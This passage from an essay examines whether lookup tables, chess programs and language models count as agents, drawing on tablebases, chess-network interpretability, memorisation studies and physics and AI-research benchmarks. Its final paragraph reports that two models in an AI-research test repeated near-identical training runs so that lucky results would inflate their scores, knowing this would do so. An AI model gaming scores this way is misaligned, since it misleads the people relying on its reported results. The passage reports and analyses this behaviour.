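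Floridi and Sanders apply this to software that learns. The software meets all three criteria for someone who sees only how it interacts with its environment, but someone who reads the code sees it following rules, so at that level it isn't adaptable and isn't an agent. Our learner is an example, since its code contains 12 numbers and a fixed rule for updating them.

In 1961 Donald Michie described a machine that learned noughts and crosses using about 300 matchboxes, one for each position it could face. Beads in each box stood for the possible moves, and the operator drew one at random to choose the machine's move. After a defeat he removed the beads for the moves the machine had made, and after a win he added more of them. A spectator at a single game would see no learning, but one who watched a long series would see the machine improve. Someone who knew the instructions and could see inside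 the boxes would find only a fixed procedure for moving beads. By Floridi and Sanders's criteria, only the spectator at the long series was watching an agent. A complete table of the machine's moves over the same series would look just as adaptable to that spectator.

But reading the learner's code doesn't stop its scores from changing. If anything, the reader has better evidence than the user that the robot adapts, because she can see how it adapts. If a complete description of a mechanism were enough to show that it isn't adaptable, a complete description of a person's brain would show that the person isn't adaptable either. Floridi and Sanders can reply that neurons are the wrong level for talking about agents, but they would then need to explain why the user's level is the right one for a machine. *Levels of abstraction and morality*, a critical chapter on their work, describes their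 moral agents as essentially systems viewed through a particular level, and finds difficulties with all three criteria.

Abel and colleagues, who also make agency relative to a choice of description, quote Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so what matters is what it is adaptive *to*. This is a good reason to specify what each robot responds to. The counting table responds to a run of clean readings, the learner to crossed wires, and the planner to a change in the value of a clean square. These are facts about the robots whichever level of description we choose. Our purposes affect only which of them we use the word "agent" for.

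### What the threshold is for

Someone who wants to *predict* what a system will do in untested situations doesn't need a sharp threshold, because she can work with probabilities. Knowing how the system works gives her evidence. For example, if she knows that her robot is the planner and not the fixed scorer, she can expect its behaviour to change as soon as someone changes the value of a clean square.

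Responsibility is different, because a court has to decide whom to hold liable. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, 2008) compares the user's view of a machine with the designer's and considers machines that work from unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable tables. It argues that a machine with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. It also argues that even if a machine has a fully modifiable table and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency, its designer keeps strong moral responsibility. If this is right, showing that a machine is an agent doesn't excuse the people who built it.

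*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* assigns responsibility without ranking systems by how much agency they have. If someone has authorised a system to act for them, that person is responsible for it; otherwise, its current owner is. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, separates legal from moral agency. Given this distinction, the law could treat a machine as an agent without assuming that it is a moral agent. The legal threshold could then be set partly for convenience, as the age of adulthood is.

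A system has *moral standing* if we can wrong it, and agency is a poor guide to whether it does. A newborn baby has moral standing, although Räz holds that nobody is an agent at birth. The learner meets several definitions of agency with only 12 numbers, yet few people would hesitate to switch it off. Kagan and colleagues think that two systems with the same informational properties should be described the same way, whatever they are made of, but deny that this makes them morally equivalent.

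### Questions that decide between the positions

If a definition of agency only has to cover things we might actually encounter, it can ignore a complete table for conversation, which is only logically possible. But we would still have to decide whether to call a table for a simple task an agent. The full table for the vacuum cleaner, for example, takes up about 270 bytes, so it could exist.

People who agree about that may still disagree about whether a table's origin matters. McDermott's compiler would turn the planner into 1,364 rows, and a designer could write the same rows by hand. McDermott would exclude only the handwritten copy, and Butlin draws a similar line between learned and designed tables. Origin is clearly relevant to responsibility, since it shows who chose the responses. It is less clear why origin should affect whether the robot is acting, since the robot would do the same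 thing for the same immediate reasons with either copy.

People also disagree about whether a system must exercise its agency at run time. The planner compares nine sequences of actions before every move, while the table compiled from it compares none. If agency required a comparison before each action, much habitual human action would not count. A weaker requirement is that the system still has purposes that could lead it to reconsider. The planner and the sailor with her plan for each alarm meet this requirement, but the compiled table does not.

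Finally, agency may require a response to *new goals*. Suppose the owner decides that only square A needs to be clean. She can change the planner's value for a clean B from 1 to 0, and the planner will then leave a dirty B and head for A. To get the same result, she has to change 341 rows in the full table but only one in the merged table, so the number of edits isn't a good test. More importantly, with either table she has to work out herself which action the new goal calls for, whereas the planner computes it.

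A complete table can respond to a new goal too, if its designer has foreseen it. Suppose the robot has a button that its owner can press at any step to signal that square B no longer matters. Each step now has 8 possible inputs, so a complete table for five steps needs 37,448 rows. When the owner presses the button, this table changes course at the same moment as a planner with the same button. Anyone who says that only the planner has taken on a new goal must be relying on what happens inside the planner.

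## What game programs and language models show about stored answers

Chess programmers have built complete tables for part of their game, although no complete table for conversation could exist. An *endgame tablebase* lists every arrangement of a few pieces and the result of perfect play from each. It has one entry per position, whatever moves led there, so it resembles the vacuum cleaner's four-row table and needs no time limit.

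### Perfect play from a table

Programmers build a tablebase backwards from checkmate. For a king and queen against a lone king, the program only has to consider ten squares for the lone king, because the board is symmetrical. That leaves at most 60 squares for the other king and 62 for the queen, so there are at most 10 × 60 × 62 = 37,200 arrangements.

The program gives every checkmate the number 0. If White can move to a 0, the position gets a 1. If every move Black can make leads to a 1, the position gets a 2, and so on. Where d(s) is the number of single moves before mate from position s, and s′ is a position one move later,

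d(s) = 1 + the smallest d(s′) that keeps the win, if the winning side is to move

d(s) = 1 + the largest d(s′), if the losing side is to move

Any position that still has no number at the end is a draw.

| Pieces, including kings | Positions | Storage (Syzygy format) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 26 kilobytes |
| 5 | 26 billion | 980 megabytes |
| 6 | 3.8 trillion | 160 gigabytes |
| 7 | 424 trillion | 18.4 terabytes |
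| 8 (unfinished) | 38,000 trillion | about 2,000 terabytes |

The seven-piece table needs only about a third of a bit per position, because neighbouring entries are alike and compress well. But each extra piece multiplies the number of positions by roughly a hundred, and a game starts with 32.

To play, a program looks up the position each legal move would lead to and picks the move that wins fastest. It doesn't search through the opponent's replies, yet it plays perfectly, including some wins that take more than 500 moves. Because it compares stored numbers, it is a little like the fixed scorer in the previous section. But a programmer could store the best move in each row instead, and the play would be the same. All the searching happened while the table was being built, as Garrabrant's claim about causal history would lead us to expect.

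The numbers in a chess table are computed for one aim, so giving the program a different aim means computing a different table. In one textbook position, White can either capture a rook or give check. A program using a table that counts moves to mate gives check and mates on the second move, while one using a table that counts moves to the next winning capture or mate takes the rook and mates on the third.

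### Strong chess without search

Most strong chess programs examine many possible continuations before they move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a neural network could play without doing this. For every position in 10 million online games, they had the chess program Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to predict these estimates. During a game, the network scores each legal move and the program plays the one with the highest score.

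The program solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions were in the training data. It also reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that memorisation can't explain these results, since almost every game soon reaches a position that wasn't in the training data.

The rating needs some care, because the same network rated only 2299 against other programs. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks because nobody has tested them in slow games, which would be needed to settle whether they play at that level. But the argument against memorisation doesn't depend on whether they count as grandmasters.

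In the terms used here, this program is a learned chooser. Ruoss and colleagues also trained networks to output a move directly, without scoring the alternatives. Small networks of this kind solved 66 per cent of the puzzles, while small networks that scored moves solved 83 per cent. Most of the gap seems to come from the amount of training data, because each position supplies one best move but about thirty scores. So explicitly comparing options may matter less to a network's play than one would expect.

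When the program is winning easily, several moves may all have the highest possible score, and it has no record of what it was doing a move ago. It can therefore start on one way of forcing mate, switch to another, and occasionally fail to win. A tablebase that recorded only "win", "draw" or "loss" would have the same problem, which tablebases avoid by recording the number of moves to mate.

Positions that researchers deliberately keep out of training make it easier to judge how far such networks go beyond it. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a similar network to output moves directly. They first removed from the training data about 2.5 million positions that can arise only after a pawn promotes, such as those with three white queens. They then tested the network on positions of that kind and on stranger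 ones, leaving it free to make illegal moves.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| From ordinary games | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the excluded kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Games with extra pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

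The network's knowledge of how pieces move seems to carry over to boards unlike any in its training, but its ability to pick good moves carries over less well. Some of the fall in the last column is misleading, because a player with three queens often has many winning moves and Stockfish can rank only one of them first. The excluded puzzles avoid this problem because each has a single right answer, and the network did almost as well on them as usual.

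### Look-ahead inside a network

A network that chooses well in new positions might still rely on rules of thumb about the present board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the network in Leela Chess Zero also computes future moves. The program normally combines this network with a search, but the study examined the network alone. The network handles each of the 64 squares separately at first and passes information between them, so researchers can examine what it records about a given square.

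In one of Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook mates on h4. If the network chooses the first move by looking ahead, its activity for h4 should affect that choice. They ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its activity for a single square into a run on the original board. At one middle layer, the average effect of doing this for the square of the player's *next* move was large enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most damaging of the unrelated squares would have cut it only to about 37 per cent. A simple decoder could also predict the player's next move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy.

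Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, so they showed only that it looks ahead in some hard positions. A later paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025), reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and that it considers more than one line of play. How much it looks ahead varies greatly from position to position.

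Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found thousands of puzzles that the network solves at a middle layer and then gets wrong. They repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead was working normally. But most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the network's activity away from safety, it recovered the right answer in 71.7 per cent of cases.

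This complicates accounts that look for agent structure inside a system. The network contains something like a search for a good plan, but in these positions the plan doesn't determine the move. An investigator who finds such structure also has to show that it controls what the system does.

### The claim that language models are lookup tables

Language models write text one piece, or token, at a time by predicting which token comes next. Many people have described them as huge lookup tables. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, a draft essay, makes this idea testable by proposing that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. Models have far more data than any person, but they generalise less well. The essay's example is "chmess", chess with slightly different rules. A person might be a little worse at chmess than at chess, while a language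 model would be much worse.

The theory describes a system that answers from memory, so its claims depend on which tasks count as similar to the training data. The essay accepts that a model can handle a rare task by splitting it into common ones, such as multiplying 132 by 832 and naming the capital of Bolivia. But a system that can split up a new task, solve the parts and combine the results is doing more than returning the nearest stored answer. If any task a model can split up counts as similar to its training data, the theory will be hard to refute.

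A subtler version is that models store *circuits* instead of answers. A circuit is a short calculation that the network can perform in one pass through its layers. On this view, a model holds a vast number of circuits in the same parameters and applies whichever ones suit the text so far. Most of the searching has already happened during training. This would explain why a model that fails at something often tries another standard approach instead of working out what went wrong.

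Critics of this view point out that a model writing a long answer makes many passes, one after another. Later passes can use the tokens already written and much of the model's earlier internal activity, so many short calculations can add up to a long one. People also get by with small working memories and rules of thumb. According to a 2025 post on the blog Computational Complexity, advances in AI show that circuits of limited depth are far more powerful than computer scientists expected.

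Even if the circuit view is right, it doesn't make a language model a stored-answer system. A pocket calculator also has a fixed set of circuits, but it doesn't store the product of every pair of numbers. *against llm reductionism* makes a related objection to calling models "just" lookup tables. It accepts that the comparison is partly true, but argues that people wrongly conclude from it that models only memorise and can't cope with anything unlike their training data.

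One can also try to imitate a language model with actual tables. An *n-gram* rule looks at the last few tokens and returns whatever most often followed them in the training text. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024) found that such rules could match up to 79 per cent of a model's top predictions on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. But the method picks a suitable rule for each prediction after seeing what the model predicted, so it doesn't supply a table that could replace the model.

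### How much a model can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (John Morris and colleagues, 2025) measured storage directly. The team trained hundreds of models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, including many on random strings. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model that predicts them must have memorised them. As the data grew, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. On ordinary text, models memorised particular passages until they were roughly full, then relied more on general patterns.

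At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters could store 3.6 trillion bits. Shieber's formula gives the length of conversation that a table of this size could cover:

log₂(3.6 × 10¹²) / 16.67 ≈ 2.5 seconds

This is enough for the judge to say about eight words. A model that can discuss a long document is therefore not a complete table. Harwood's bound on program length also suggests this.

The same figure gives a rough estimate of how much the chess network could have memorised, although Morris and colleagues measured language models. With 270 million parameters, the network could hold about 970 million bits, or less than a fifteenth of a bit for each of its 15.3 billion training scores. It couldn't have stored the scores one by one, so it must have used what they have in common.

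These calculations don't rule out a system that relies on memorised answers and a good measure of nearness, so looking inside the model is more informative. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traces how one of the company's models wrote rhyming couplets. The first line of one couplet ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the representation of that word, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". The planned ending therefore helped determine the words before it, much as the rook's future square helped determine the knight move.

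### Physics problems with unpublished answers

A model that only retrieves answers should fail on problems whose answers nobody has published. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert would need about a day or less to solve a typical one. The answers are numbers or short sequences that a model couldn't easily guess. Each model attempted the whole set twice, once with web search and once without. It received no human hints but could write and run programs.

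| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Chandra and colleagues infer from the small differences between the columns that the models have memorised much of the physics literature. Many of the problems need formulas that a person would have to look up. So the models do store a great deal, but they store material for working out an answer, like the facts in a planner's model of a house.

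One problem that shows the difference well was to redo, in four dimensions, a calculation that physicists had published for a five-dimensional spacetime. Gemini and GLM found the published paper and used its five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is the mistake one would expect from a system that repeats memorised answers. Solving the problem required adapting the equations, writing a program to solve them and taking care at points where they break down.

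Some answers may have leaked, because a few of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems. The best evidence against leaks is that the graders at first marked several of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, then discovered that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions, so the model can't have copied those answers from the experts.

Most of the problems extend known techniques, however, so a defender of the lookup-table theory could say that the training data contained similar enough tasks. That may be true, but then "similar" includes problems that take a specialist a day, and the theory implies little about the limits of a model.

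A model's written reasoning also doesn't always show how it reached its answer, even when the answer is right. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory. The strongest scored above 95 per cent, but models sometimes reached the correct answer through steps that didn't support it.

### A training method the models had not seen

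Results are much weaker when the task is to find a new method instead of extending a known one. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a better way of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time. The standard was a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method or had internet access.

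On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but the figure fell to 15 per cent after allowing for how much its method slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying techniques already available to Sol. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

The models' poor results on an unfamiliar task look like good evidence for the lookup-table theory, but Epoch's tests of two newer models count against it. These models had probably been trained on the paper and seemed to recall its details, yet they still fell short of the original result. If having the answer in the training data were enough for success, they should have matched it. A defender of the theory could reply that a description of a method isn't an example of carrying it out, and that training data includes few records of researchers doing so.

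The test covers only one invention, and a published success is a hard standard because most ideas researchers try don't work. But *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and argues that the usual tests focus on narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

### Working out an answer is not enough for agency

A pocket calculator doesn't use stored answers, but that doesn't make it an agent in more than the loose sense. Using stored answers doesn't rule out agency either. The sailor with her plan for each alarm acts on stored answers, and Dennett can predict a tablebase very well by supposing that it wants to checkmate as quickly as possible.

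The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained clearly isn't a table, but it wouldn't count as an agent under most of the stricter accounts. It learned by imitating Stockfish's estimates, and Butlin denies that a system trained only to imitate is an agent. Kenton and colleagues would probably exclude it because its policy no longer changes. Like the Q-learner, it also has only one score for each move, so it lacks goal-directed control.

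Miłosz and colleagues took a Leela network that had learned to copy the preferences of a search and briefly trained it further by having it play against itself, with rewards for good results. Its accuracy on puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. The further training is sensitive to the effects of moves over a whole game, so it seems to meet Butlin's conditions for agency. The original network is less clear, because the games it copied came from earlier self-play. If Butlin would count only the retrained network as an agent, the verdict depends on a difference that an opponent would barely notice.

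How close a language model comes to being an agent depends largely on the system around it. A model that answers a physics question in a single reply has little chance to respond to the effects of its actions. The same model can also run a program, read an error message and change its approach, which is closer to what Kenton and colleagues require of an agent. Chandra and colleagues let their models do this but scored only the final answers, so their results are evidence of how well the models solved problems, but not of whether they reached their solutions in one step or by revising their approach.

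Epoch's test, where the models did worst, may contain better evidence of agency. When their methods didn't work, both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky result would make a useless method look better. Their records show they recognised this would inflate their scores. Choosing an action for its expected effect on a score is close to what several accounts mean by goal-directed behaviour, even though repeating the runs did nothing to help find a new training method. Owen and Bye are more cautious, and say it is unclear how far the models were cheating deliberately, confused or behaving incoherently.
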